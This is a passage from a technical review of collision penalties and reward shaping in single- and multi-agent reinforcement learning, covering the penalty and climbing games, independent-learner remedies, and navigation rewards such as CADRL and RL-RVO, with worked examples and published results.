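Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action that earns nothing and a risky action that earns 1 point and leads to failure. With a discount factor of 0.1, the point counts as 0.1, and a penalty P, which arrives a step later, counts as 0.01 × P. The designer wants the agent to take the risky action 10% of the time.

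The best policy always takes the risky action if P is below 10, because that action then has the higher return, and never takes it if P is above 10. At exactly 10 the two actions have equal returns, so every rate of taking the risky one is optimal, and nothing in the returns steers the algorithm toward a particular rate such as 10%.

The best policy under a risk limit may have to mix actions at random, but under a fixed reward such a mixture is optimal only when the actions have exactly equal expected returns. A common way to aim for a risk limit is to adjust the penalty during training with a Lagrange multiplier, but even the ideal multiplier leaves the actions tied. Jiang, Mai and colleagues instead include the cost accumulated so far in the agent's observations and penalize only trajectories that exceed the limit.

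### When other agents decide whether a collision is avoidable

With several agents, whether robot A can avoid a collision depends partly on what robot B does. A can approach the crossing point at full speed if B always brakes for it, but has to slow down earlier if B never brakes. If B may swerve into A at any moment, A may have no safe action. The delay H also depends on the partner. A mistake may lead to contact within 10 steps with one partner, while another may take 100 steps to trap A. At γ = 0.99 with rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty of 20 exceeds the threshold for the first partner but is far below the threshold of 173 for the second.

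B may also be unpredictable. Suppose going first saves A one point compared with waiting, and the robots collide only if B does not give way. Waiting is then better only if the penalty exceeds 1 divided by the probability that B does not give way.

| How often B gives way | Penalty needed to make A wait |
|---|---|
| half the time | 2 |
| 9 times in 10 | 10 |
| 999 times in 1,000 | 1,000 |

A penalty of 5 is enough against the first version of B but not the second. The more reliably B gives way, the larger the penalty must be. The 1/p rule from the overtaking example still applies, but p now depends on another learner. The problem disappears only when B always gives way, because going first is then safe.

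Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes, but it doesn't solve this problem. They count an action as safe if the agent can then keep its probability of ever failing below a limit p, and they assume that any other action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula requires qγ^H to be greater than p, but they note that q cannot exceed p, so in general no penalty meets the condition. For example, under a 5% limit, an action with a 4.9% risk is safe and one with a 5.1% risk is not, but a penalty of 100 separates their average returns by only 0.2 points, which a slightly better task reward can outweigh.

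Another option is to prepare for the worst the other agents could do. Massiani and colleagues expect their results to carry over to outside disturbances if one replaces the viability kernel with a smaller set, the states from which the agent can avoid failure whatever the disturbance. Treating the other robots as disturbances would give a penalty threshold that holds however they behave. In a crowded room, though, this set may be empty, because a surrounded robot cannot escape if the others drive into it. In that case, Massiani and colleagues recommend a limit on risk instead and expect penalties to make the resulting policy worse. Their two-action example shows that a fixed penalty cannot reliably enforce such a limit.

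The formula of Nangue Tasse and colleagues has the same problem. If B often hits A whatever A does, A's controllability is close to zero and the formula gives an enormous penalty, even though no penalty would help A much. Their learning rule may also make the penalty too large. It uses the lowest value the critic has ever predicted, so if collisions caused by untrained partners push that value down early on, A's penalty stays high after the partners have improved.

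The single-agent theory applies if one controller chooses both robots' actions, because the pair then acts as a single agent. In that case, a large enough penalty makes the best joint policy safe wherever safety is possible. This guarantee does not hold for robots that learn separately. If B gives way increasingly often during training but does not become fully reliable, a penalty that was large enough at the start may be too small by the end.

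## Two agents passing in a corridor: when a severe penalty teaches both to wait

When robots learn separately, a severe penalty can keep them from finding the best joint behaviour even when that behaviour is safe. The standard example is the penalty game, a small table of rewards. Claus and Boutilier (1998) used it in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* to study how independent learners coordinate.

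### The penalty game as a corridor

Suppose two robots, A and B, meet head-on in a corridor just wide enough for them to pass. Each keeps to its own right, keeps to its own left or waits, without knowing what the other will do. Both receive the same reward:

| | B keeps right | B waits | B keeps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps right | 10 | 0 | k |
| A waits | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A keeps left | k | 0 | 10 |

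The robots pass each other if both keep right or both keep left. If one keeps right and the other keeps left, they end up on the same side of the corridor and collide. The collision penalty is k, a negative number. Passing on the right, passing on the left and waiting together are all Nash equilibria, meaning neither robot can gain by changing its choice alone. But waiting together earns only a fifth as much as passing.

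Early in training, B chooses more or less at random. A then earns an average of (10 + k)/3 by keeping right or left and 2/3 by waiting, so waiting looks better when k is below −8. Moving earns an average of 0 at k = −10 and −30 at k = −100.

B sees the same averages, so both robots start to wait more often, which makes waiting look even better. If B waits 90% of the time, A earns 1.8 on average by waiting and at most 1 by moving. At that point, neither robot would gain by switching to moving on its own, even without the penalty.

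This effect is called relative overgeneralization. Wei and Luke (2016) define it in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* as agents preferring a worse equilibrium to the best one because their actions in the worse equilibrium do better against arbitrary choices by their partners.

This problem differs from the noise in the overtaking example, where a learner with enough episodes would eventually get an accurate estimate and choose correctly. Here, waiting can have the higher average return even when the averages are exact, because they are computed with B moving at random rather than as it could learn to move.

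A prefers passing to waiting only if B is predictable enough. If B never waits and keeps right with probability q, A's expected reward is 10q + k(1 − q) for keeping right and 0 for waiting. So q must exceed 50% at k = −10, 91% at k = −100 and 99% at k = −1,000. B needs A to be equally predictable, and neither agent is while both are still exploring.

### How often learners find the best outcome

Claus and Boutilier tested this with Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q of each action's value and moves it part of the way toward each new reward r:

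Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. The learners at first chose almost at random, then gradually came to favour the action with the highest estimate. They reached one of the two best outcomes less often as the penalty k became more severe, over a range from 0 to −100, with results averaged over 100 trials. At k = −100, Claus and Boutilier considered it virtually certain that both learners would settle on the safe action.

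Some learners could see the other agent's actions and kept a separate estimate for each of the nine pairs of actions, so they could learn that matching sides earns 10. But they still ended up waiting, because they chose their own action by averaging those estimates over the other agent's past actions.

Later results were more favourable. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, tuned the schedule by which exploration fades, largely by trial and error. Plain Q-learning then reached a best outcome in 97% of 500 trials at k = −100, but changing one setting of the schedule could make it fail. Another algorithm, WoLF-PHC, succeeded in every trial at k = 0 and in none at k = −100. A severe penalty therefore doesn't always teach both agents to wait, but the outcome under one depends heavily on the algorithm and its settings.

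Claus and Boutilier's second example, the climbing game, is harder for plain Q-learning although its penalty is only 30:

| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1: b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1: c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Against a random partner, agent 1's actions a, b and c earn an average of −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67. Agent 2 also does best with c, so the pair starts by earning 5. Agent 1 can then raise the reward to 6 by switching to b, after which agent 2 can raise it to 7 by doing the same. They stop there because an agent that tries a alone brings both −30.

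The corridor has no such intermediate steps, because the reward falls from 2 to 0 if one robot moves while the other waits. In the climbing game, agents can leave the safest action, improve steadily and still miss the best outcome, a reward of 11. Matignon and colleagues' tuned Q-learners reached it in 16% of trials, and Wei and Luke found almost the same rate, 1,661 in 10,000 runs.

### Learning less from bad outcomes

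If most early collisions happen because the partner is still exploring, a learner may do better to ignore them. Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller introduced in 2000, ignores them completely, because it raises an action's estimate after a better result and never lowers it. In the corridor, the estimates become 10 for keeping right, 10 for keeping left and 2 for waiting, however severe the penalty k is.

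That leaves a tie between right and left, and two robots that break it differently will collide. Claus and Boutilier saw this problem at k = −10, where purely optimistic exploration did poorly. Their variants that also took account of the partner's past choices reached a best outcome every time. Distributed Q-learning breaks the tie with the convention that an agent keeps its current choice until another action has a strictly higher estimate, so both robots stay with the first side on which they pass.

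Hysteretic Q-learning is less extreme. It uses the normal learning rate α when an estimate rises and a smaller rate β when it falls. Against a random partner in the corridor, the estimate for keeping right levels off where the upward and downward corrections balance:

α(10 − Q) = β(Q − 0) + β(Q − k)

Solving this for Q, and doing the same for waiting, shows that moving looks better as long as k is above −8α/β. With equal rates, the threshold is −8, as before. When β is a tenth of α, the threshold drops to −80, so a penalty of 10 no longer makes waiting look better, but a penalty of 100 still does.

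Lenient learning changes the degree of optimism over time. Each action has a temperature T that starts high and falls whenever the agent uses the action. In Wei and Luke's version, a disappointing reward lowers the estimate only with probability 1 − e^(−1/(θT)), where θ controls how long the leniency lasts. With their default settings, T starts at 50 and shrinks by 0.5% per use. The learner therefore lowers its estimate after about 2% of disappointing rewards at first, 22% after 500 uses and 95% after 1,000. By then it is close to an ordinary average-based learner, but its partner has had time to improve. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says lenient learning can outperform hysteretic learning because it adjusts optimism separately for each action.

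Wei and Luke compared these methods after tuning each one for each game. The table shows how many of 10,000 runs reached the best outcome.

| Game | Q-learning | Distributed | Hysteretic | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty game, k = −10 | 9,997 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,999 |
| Climbing game | 1,661 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,999 |
| Climbing game, one random reward | 1,820 | 2,821 | 7,454 | 9,930 |
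| Climbing game, all rewards random | 1,763 | 3,874 | 2,558 | 9,016 |

The last two rows show the weakness of optimism. In the third game, the pair b, b earns 14 or 0 with equal probability. Its average is still 7, but an optimistic learner judges b by the 14 and prefers it to the action that reliably earns 11.

### When the penalty stands for a real crash

The same weakness matters more when chance causes collisions. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, and the robots collide one time in five even when both keep right. With k = −100, keeping right together earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on average, so waiting is now the better choice. Distributed Q-learning still estimates the value of keeping right at 10, so the robots continue to collide. Hysteretic learning with β a tenth of α estimates it at about 7.3, which is also far too high.

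An optimistic learner cannot tell from its own rewards whether its partner's exploration or the slippery floor caused a crash, so it treats both kinds of crash as temporary. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) likewise notes that hysteretic learners tend to drift toward poor policies when random rewards mislead them. A lenient learner would eventually count the slippery-floor crashes in full, but only after many of them. That many crashes may be acceptable in a simulator but not with real robots.

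Optimistic learning also depends on the partner learning to cooperate. Wei and Luke paired their lenient learner with other algorithms, left at their default settings. In the climbing game, it found the best outcome in 27 of 10,000 runs with a plain Q-learner and 7 with a hysteretic one, compared with 9,999 when both agents were lenient. In the penalty game, it still succeeded in 8,475 runs with the Q-learner. A robot that shares a corridor with another company's robots cannot count on them to learn to cooperate.

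Deep learning versions of these methods keep the same idea. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applied leniency to neural networks. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that samples several situations that could follow an action and learns from the one with the highest estimated value.

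### Predators that stop hunting

In 2019 and 2020, researchers found the same effect in larger tasks with neural networks. In their predator-prey games, agents on a grid receive a reward when at least two catch a prey together and a penalty when one tries alone. These games have the same structure as the corridor, although the penalty is for failed cooperation rather than a collision. In both, an action that is rewarded when a partner cooperates is penalized when no partner does.

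Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, gave the team 1 point for a joint capture and tried penalties of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. They compared their method with two established ones, VDN and QMIX, which train the agents together but give each agent its own scores so that it can later act alone. VDN estimates the value of a joint action by adding the individual scores. QMIX allows more complicated combinations, as long as raising one agent's score never lowers the total.

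At a penalty of 0.5, all the methods learned to hunt. With four predators and a penalty of 1 or 1.5, the VDN and QMIX agents learned to run away from the prey. QTRAN, which learns a separate value for the joint action without the restrictions that VDN and QMIX impose, did better. However, one of its two versions also failed to earn a positive reward in the hardest setting.

Individual scores are not enough in the corridor, because keeping right should score high when B keeps right and low when B keeps left, but A has only one score for it. If VDN gives equal weight to all nine pairs of actions when fitting its sum, it ranks A's actions by their average reward against a random partner. It therefore ranks waiting highest once k is below −8, as an independent learner does.

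Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, showed that QMIX has a similar limitation. They used a table from the QTRAN paper in which the best pair of actions earns 8, a pair in which only one agent plays its part of the best pair earns −12, and all other pairs earn 0. Even with the exact value of every pair, QMIX estimates the best pair at −12, because a higher estimate would force larger errors on the other pairs. Their remedy gives less weight to errors on pairs that look less promising, and they proved that with a suitable weight the method always identifies the best pair.

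In *Deep Coordination Graphs*, Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2019) instead train a network to learn a value for each pair of actions by each pair of agents. Eight agents with six actions each have about 1.7 million joint actions, but only 1,008 such combinations (28 pairs of agents × 36 pairs of actions). Learning values for pairs lets the network distinguish a joint capture from a lone attempt without ignoring any penalties. However, the agents must exchange messages or have a central controller whenever they act, and two robots that can exchange messages in a corridor could simply agree on a side.

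Böhmer and colleagues tested eight predators and eight prey on a 10 × 10 grid and gave 10 points for each capture. Other researchers then adopted this task or close variants.

| Source | Capture reward | Penalty for a lone attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 1 | 1 or 1.5, four predators | VDN and QMIX avoid the prey |
| Böhmer and colleagues | 10 | 1.5 | VDN fails completely |
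| Böhmer and colleagues | 10 | 2 | VDN, QMIX and independent Q-learning score 0, while the coordination graph succeeds |
| Rashid and colleagues | 10 | 2 | QMIX and three other methods fail, while weighted QMIX and QTRAN succeed |

A penalty of 1.5 or 2 can make hunting look unprofitable even when a capture earns 10. Suppose a partner is already beside the prey and picks one of its six actions at random. An attempt then succeeds one time in six, so at a penalty of 2 its average value is (10 − 5 × 2)/6 = 0. Usually no partner is in position, so even a smaller penalty can be enough. Once the agents stop attempting captures, they no longer see the reward that could change their estimates. In the same task, *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes agents crowding into a corner. A central network that received every agent's observations also failed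 under a penalty, so using a single controller does not guarantee that training will succeed, although it removes the problem in principle.

Policy gradient methods can also have this problem. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) showed this by analysis, and Shi and Liu found it in experiments in *CURO* (2022). They address it by training first on versions of the task with an altered reward, which is related to raising the collision penalty during training.

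Researchers disagree about how much of the predator-prey result comes from too little exploration. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites work that found this to be the main cause and reports good performance from VDN with a longer exploration schedule. Rashid and colleagues' calculation rules out too little exploration as the only cause for QMIX, because their example includes every action. In a full game, though, the data also depend on the partners' behavior, which changes as they learn. The penalties at which methods failed in 2019 and 2020 are therefore best read as specific to their training setups, as with Matignon and colleagues' exploration schedules.

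### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments support that reading. In *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), VDN learned to hunt at a penalty of 2 but failed completely at 4. In Böhmer and colleagues' experiments, it had scored 0 at a penalty of 2. Weighted QMIX and QTRAN handled the ambiguous rewards, though QTRAN learned slowly.

The problem still occurs in recent work. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) added a penalty for failed coordination to a game in which agents select actions simultaneously, and the success of every comparison method dropped sharply. The paper's own method, which models how each agent's action depends on the others', remained robust. Without the links between agents, the method failed in the same way as independent learners. The penalty and climbing games are also still used as tests, for example in *Policy-Conditioned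 Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*.

Other recent work shows that moderate penalties can help. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained agents for the cooperative cooking game Overcooked and tested them with partners they had not trained with. Its penalty applies to a selected set of states rather than to collisions. In one experiment across three kitchens, agents trained without the penalty coordinated worst. Performance improved as the penalty grew, then declined when it became too large.

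*Coordination Matters* (2026) found that a mild penalty barely affected the task return when five agents divided up twelve jobs. When agents' choices conflict, some of them lose out and stand idle. Subtracting 1 point for each losing agent reduced conflicts by 22.4%, 11.7% and 3.8% for three learning methods, while the return from the task itself changed by less than 0.4%. One likely reason is that an agent can avoid a conflict by choosing another job, whereas a robot in the corridor can avoid the risk of a collision only by waiting.

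## Ground robots crossing paths: proximity penalties and freezing

The robots in the corridor chose once between moving and waiting. Real wheeled robots choose a new velocity several times a second, so they can also slow down, swerve or squeeze past. Much of the research on training them builds on one short reward function.

### The CADRL reward

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CADRL for robots that can observe each other's positions and velocities but not each other's goals. At each step a robot receives

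- 1 if it reaches its goal
- −0.25 if it collides
- −0.1 − d/2 if the gap d to the other robot is less than 0.2 metres
- 0 otherwise.

There is no penalty per step, so only discounting favors reaching the goal sooner. The robot predicts where each of a set of candidate velocities would lead and picks the one with the highest reward plus predicted future value. A neural network predicts this value. It learned first from 500 trajectories generated by ORCA, an established collision-avoidance method that involves no learning, and then from simulated encounters in which both robots used the network. The learned paths improved the time to reach the goal by more than 26% over ORCA's.

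The third line of the reward looks wrong because the minus sign before d/2 makes the penalty grow as the robots move apart, up to the edge of the comfort zone. *Motion Planning Among Dynamic, Decision-Making Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Chen and How, 2018) and *Collision Avoidance in Pedestrian-Rich Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), two later papers from the same group, have a plus sign there, though with different coefficients.

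| Distance term | Just before contact | Gap of 0.1 m | Just under 0.2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 − d/2 (2016) | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| −0.1 + 0.05d (2018) | −0.10 | −0.095 | −0.09 |
| −0.1 + d/2 (2019) | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0 |

Only the 2019 version falls smoothly to zero at the edge of the zone, as a proximity penalty should, so the minus sign is probably a misprint. *Reward Shaping with Subgoals for Social Navigation* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021) repeats it in an experiment with one robot and one simulated person. The error may matter less than it seems, because under all three versions a robot avoids the penalty by staying 0.2 metres away, which is the separation Chen, Liu and colleagues expected from good paths.

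Nobody in the group seems to have tuned these numbers. The 2019 paper leaves optimising them, including the −0.25 collision penalty, to future work. That penalty is small compared with the goal reward of 1, but in the group's simulator, gym-collision-avoidance, a collision also ends the episode, so the robot loses the goal reward too. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025), which concerns one robot among people, still uses 1, −0.25 and a 0.2-metre zone.

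### Paying for progress

A robot that starts with random behaviour almost never reaches its goal, so under the CADRL reward it almost never sees anything positive. Everett and colleagues had to train their network on example trajectories before reinforcement learning could begin. Long, Fan and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Optimally Decentralized Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need for this by paying for every bit of progress. Their robots receive

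- 15 for arriving within 0.1 metres of the goal
- 2.5 per metre of progress toward it, and −2.5 per metre of retreat
- −15 for a collision
- −0.1 times the turning speed, if that exceeds 0.7 radians per second.

The turning penalty is meant to keep the motion smooth. At the maximum turning speed of 1 radian per second, it subtracts 0.1 from the reward at each step, as much as the robot gains by moving 4 centimetres closer to its goal.

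The progress term is almost potential-based shaping, with a potential of −2.5 times the remaining distance. The exact form would multiply the new potential by the discount factor, here 0.99. Omitting that factor is equivalent to adding a penalty of 0.025 per step for every metre left to the goal. The term therefore guides the robot to the goal and mildly favours getting there sooner.

Long and colleagues trained one policy, shared by all robots and based on laser scanner readings, first with 20 robots in open space and then with 58 in seven more varied scenarios. They tested it on robots that started around a circle and crossed to the opposite side, with 50 repeats per case. A robot succeeded if it arrived in time without a collision. Every robot succeeded in groups of up to 15, and 96.5% did in groups of 20. The success rate of NH-ORCA, a version of ORCA for robots that cannot move sideways,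 fell from 100% with four robots to 78% with 20, even though it received every robot's exact position and velocity.

This reward has no proximity penalty, so the robots, like Hao's robot arm, have no lasting reason to leave a margin. *Realtime Collision Avoidance for Mobile Robots in Dense Crowds* (2020) raises the same objection for robots among people, where a close pass matters even when nobody gets hurt.

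### Why distance is a poor warning

A distance-based penalty brings back the problem that closeness is only a proxy for danger. Suppose two robots that make ten decisions a second travel side by side for two seconds, 15 centimetres apart. Under the 2019 formula, each loses 0.025 per step, or 0.5 in total, which is twice the penalty for a collision. If they instead drive straight at each other, each at 1 metre per second, they lose nothing until the gap falls below 0.2 metres, a tenth of a second before impact.

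The original CADRL reward partly avoided this. Its d was the smallest gap predicted over the next short interval, assuming the other robot kept its velocity, so a head-on approach could trigger the penalty early. Everett and colleagues replaced the prediction with the current distance because the prediction doesn't account for how others react.

*Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Everett and colleagues, 2017) used a penalty that depends on direction. To make robots pass on the right, the reward function penalized a robot whenever another approached from ahead on its right, between 1 and 4 metres away. This penalty breaks the tie between left and right that the corridor robots also faced. After 700 training episodes, the robots followed the rule in every validation case. With penalty regions 30% smaller, they needed 1,250 episodes, and larger regions could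 make training unstable. The size of the regions made little difference to the final behaviour, because robots that follow the rule rarely enter them.

### Shaping by velocity obstacles

A more general remedy is to penalize a robot for its velocity instead of its position. The velocity obstacle of robot B is the set of velocities that would make robot A collide with B if B kept its own velocity. On a plot of A's possible velocities, this set is a cone with its tip at B's velocity. To avoid B, A picks a velocity outside the cone.

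If both robots do this in full, they swerve twice as much as they need to. The reciprocal velocity obstacle (RVO) splits the avoidance between them by moving the tip of the cone to the average of the two velocities. Suppose robots A and B, each with a radius of 0.3 metres, are 4 metres apart, centre to centre, and approach head-on, both moving at 1 metre per second. If A had to avoid B alone, it would need a sideways speed of about 0.30 metres per second. Under the reciprocal rule, each needs about 0.15.

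Han, Chen and colleagues (2022) turned this into a reward in a system called RL-RVO, described in *Reinforcement Learned Distributed Multi-Robot Navigation with Reciprocal Velocity Obstacle Shaped Rewards*. Let t be the predicted time in seconds until the robot's first collision if nothing changes velocity.

| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Velocity outside every RVO, or t above 5 | 0.3 − (difference from desired velocity) |
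| Velocity inside an RVO, t between 0.1 and 5 | 0.3 − 1.2/(t + 0.2) |
| t at or below 0.1 | −3.6/(t + 0.2) |

The desired velocity is full speed straight toward the goal. In the head-on example, the collision is 1.7 seconds away, so a robot that drives on receives a reward of −0.33 per step, while one that swerves by 0.15 metres per second receives about 0.15. If the robot keeps driving, the reward falls to −0.7 at one second before the collision, −12 at a tenth of a second and −18 at contact. The two robots travelling side by side have no predicted collision and receive the full 0.3. There is no separate collision penalty because the large negative rewards near contact serve the same purpose.

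Han and colleagues trained with up to 10 robots on a circle and tested with 6 to 20, running 100 episodes for each setting. With 20 robots on the circle, RL-RVO succeeded in 90% of episodes, NH-ORCA in 80%, SARL (a learned method for moving through crowds) in 71% and Everett and colleagues' system in 34%. From random starting positions, the success rates were 92%, 65%, 60% and 36%, respectively.

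These systems differ in much more than their rewards. A second experiment, with eight robots, changed one component at a time:

| Success rate | Circle | Random | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-RVO | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Distance-based reward | 93% | 71% | 58% |
| Plain positions and velocities as input | 97% | 53% | 29% |

The reward clearly mattered outside the circle scenario on which the robots had trained, but the input mattered more. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the distance-based reward, which Han and colleagues acknowledge does not match their RVO inputs. They took that reward from Long and colleagues, whose published version rewards progress and penalizes collisions but does not penalize closeness. So the experiment shows that RVO shaping beats progress plus a collision penalty, but not by how much it beats a proximity penalty.

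### Shaping by time to collision

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Imminent Collision for Multi-robot Navigation*, dispense with the cone and use only the time to collision, τ. Let Δp be the difference between the two robots' positions, Δv the difference between their velocities and r the sum of their radii. They touch when the distance between their centres equals r:

|Δp + Δv τ| = r

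Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in τ. With a = Δv·Δv, b = Δp·Δv and c = Δp·Δp − r², the earlier solution is

τ = c / (−b + √D), where D = b² − ac

In the head-on example, a = 4, b = −8 and c = 15.64, so D = 1.44 and τ = 15.64/9.2 = 1.7 seconds. When robots travel side by side at equal speed, Δv is zero, so D is also zero and the method predicts no collision.

Studies of pedestrians found that people avoid one another as if a repulsive force grew with a power of 1/τ and faded out beyond a time horizon. Chen, Cao and colleagues turn τ into a penalty by computing this force and using its magnitude as a cost at every step. With an exponent of 2 and a horizon of 3 seconds, chosen here only for illustration, the cost grows about tenfold when the time to a head-on collision falls from two seconds to one. A second cost grows with the difference between the robot's velocity and its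 preferred one. The reward consists only of these two costs, with no goal bonus or fixed collision penalty, so a robot can score at most zero.

Oddly, for the same τ, the formula penalises a glancing contact more than a direct hit, because the force has √D in its denominator, and √D shrinks toward zero as the contact becomes more glancing. In the head-on example, shifting one robot sideways so that the two would overlap by only a centimetre raises the penalty per unit of urgency about 5.5 times, and shifting it slightly more removes the penalty. The final equation, as printed, also adds the forces from all neighbours before taking the magnitude, so two equal threats from opposite sides would cancel out, though the accompanying text describes a penalty for each neighbour.

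The method still succeeded in every simulated run, with three types of robot and 50 runs per scenario. RL-RVO succeeded in 98% of runs with 12 robots on a circle, 90% with eight robots crossing and 92% with eight in random positions. NH-ORCA's success rates were 100%, 80% and 76%. However, the gap between 92% and 100% is four runs out of 50, and the new system also had a new network that weighs neighbours by their importance. Chen, Cao and colleagues did not test the reward and the network separately.

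### Freezing

In 2010 Trautman and Krause described what they called the freezing robot problem. As Chen, Liu and colleagues summarise it, a robot predicts where everyone around it will go, then plans a path that avoids all the predicted paths. In a crowd, those paths together cover most of the space, so the planner finds no safe path and the robot stops. For example, if six people walk toward a robot across a hall six metres wide, and uncertainty widens each predicted path to a metre, the predicted paths fill the hall, even though any of the six would step aside for the robot. Better predictions of each person alone would not help much, because the robot has to take into account that people respond to it.

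The freezing problem was originally about planners, but a reward can produce the same behaviour in a learned policy. Suppose that reaching the goal is worth 0.8 after discounting, that a collision ends the episode with a penalty P, and that a robot which stays put earns nothing. Moving is then worthwhile only if the probability of a collision is below 0.8/(0.8 + P). This limit is 76% with CADRL's penalty of 0.25, 44% with a penalty of 1, and 7% with a penalty of 10. Waiting is often the right choice because the way may clear, but it becomes freezing when the way never clears, for instance because the other robots are waiting too.

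A comfort-zone penalty can have the same effect even when there is no risk of contact. Under the 2019 formula, a robot that has to spend 20 steps within 10 centimetres of its neighbours loses 20 × 0.05 = 1 point, which is the entire goal reward. If the only route is that tight, the robot does better by staying where it is.

Hosseini Semnani, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-agent Motion Planning for Dense and Dynamic Environments via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, saw this happen with several robots learning together. They started from Everett and colleagues' system and raised the collision penalty from 0.25 to 1. Most of the scenarios that had ended in a collision now ended with robots stuck. They attribute this to the larger penalty, but they had also changed other parts of the reward. They added a small reward for progress, which should work against freezing. They also halved the width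 of the comfort zone and made the penalty within it much steeper, so that a gap of 5 centimetres drew a penalty of 0.5 per step instead of about 0.1. This steeper penalty may have contributed to the freezing as much as the larger collision penalty did.

The researchers addressed freezing by adding a second controller rather than adjusting the reward further. A robot that gets stuck switches from its learned policy to a simple planner, in which neighbours repel it and the goal attracts it, and switches back afterwards. The planner also takes over when a collision is imminent or no neighbour is near. The combined system completed up to 50% more scenarios than the learned policy alone.

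### Reading success, collision and timeout rates together

An episode can end in success, a collision or a timeout, so a low collision rate may mean only that the robots stopped moving. Diao and Wang (2024) report all three rates in *Efficient Multi-agent Navigation with Lightweight DRL Policy*. The following results are for a single robot among 15 obstacles, over 1,000 runs with three of their networks. An LSTM is a network that has a memory of earlier readings, and attention lets a network vary how much weight it gives each input.

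| Network | Success | Collision | Timeout | Steps per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 67.2% | 2.4% | 30.4% | 550 |
| LSTM | 93.1% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 1,188 |
| LSTM with attention | 95.9% | 3.9% | 0.2% | 1,301 |

The network without memory got trapped in almost a third of its runs, which is visible only in the timeout rate. It had the lowest collision rate of the three and the lowest average number of steps, but that average covers only the runs in which the robot arrived, and those were probably the easy ones.

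Han and colleagues count both collisions and stuck robots as failures, so the 34% success rate they report for Everett and colleagues' system doesn't show how often its robots crashed and how often they got stuck. They mention freezing as a cause of failure but give no separate figures.

Even a timeout does not prove that a robot froze. The 2025 crowd-navigation paper, which allows 30 seconds per episode, describes timeouts as typically caused by freezing. But Diao and Wang traced some timeouts in their own experiments to robots that circled the goal without reaching it, and a slow robot also runs out of time if the limit is tight. Recording how far a robot moved before the timeout would separate these cases.

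### Rewarding motion

The obvious cure for a robot that stands still is to pay it for moving. Xiong and Chen (2025), in *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did so for a single car-like robot that has to manoeuvre out of a narrow dead end. Their reward at each step is

500 for the goal − 100 for a collision − 500 for a crash + |v| + |ω| + v cos θ

Here v is the speed, ω the turning rate and θ the angle between the robot's heading and the goal. The terms |v| and |ω| are meant to discourage freezing. They count reversing as much as driving forward because escaping often requires both.

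They also reward motion that leads nowhere. The robot's top speed is 1 metre per second, and its turning rate reaches about 3.6 radians per second at full steering lock, so it can earn nearly 4.6 points per step by shuffling back and forth. Over a full episode of 500 steps, that is about 2,290 points, more than four times the goal reward. With Xiong and Chen's discount factor of 0.99, the total falls to about 455, while a goal reached after 68 steps, their average, is worth about 250 plus whatever the robot earned on the way. The same flaw led the simulated bicycle to ride in circles. Shuffling for 22 steps can also offset the penalty for a collision.

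The trained robot usually avoided this trap, escaping from 72% of unseen dead ends, compared with 37% for the best conventional planner tested. It also averaged about five collisions per episode. Xiong and Chen did not train a version without the motion terms, so it is unclear whether those terms helped the robot escape or contributed to the collisions.

With several robots, rewarding speed also penalizes giving way, which one robot usually has to do at a crossing. Rewarding progress is safer because, as with potential-based shaping, driving in a loop yields no net reward. RL-RVO's penalty for deviating from the desired velocity also discourages standing still and cannot be exploited by driving in circles, but it can penalize waiting too heavily. A blocked robot with a desired speed of 1 metre per second loses 0.7 per step, so after 26 steps it has lost as much as the largest single penalty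 at contact. Since a collision resets the episode, crashing could result in a smaller total penalty than a long wait, as for the robot stuck behind an obstacle.

### Results with several robots

Diao and Wang argue that distance penalties make robots too cautious, and they designed their reward to avoid this. If the best route leads through a gap between two obstacles, an ordinary proximity penalty discourages the robot from taking it, and the robot may learn to go around. They kept a goal reward of 5, a collision penalty of 5 and a reward for progress, but reduced the plain distance term to almost nothing. Instead, they penalize short laser readings, with the most weight on readings in the direction the robot is turning. An obstacle beside the robot therefore adds little penalty unless the robot turns toward it.

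They tested six robots crossing a circle with five obstacles in it. The 2020 policy is a successor to Long and colleagues' system and comes from largely the same researchers.

| Method | Success | Collision | Timeout | Steps per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NH-ORCA | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1,199 |
| 2020 policy | 85.0% | 14.6% | 0.3% | 1,618 |
| LSTM | 91.9% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 981 |
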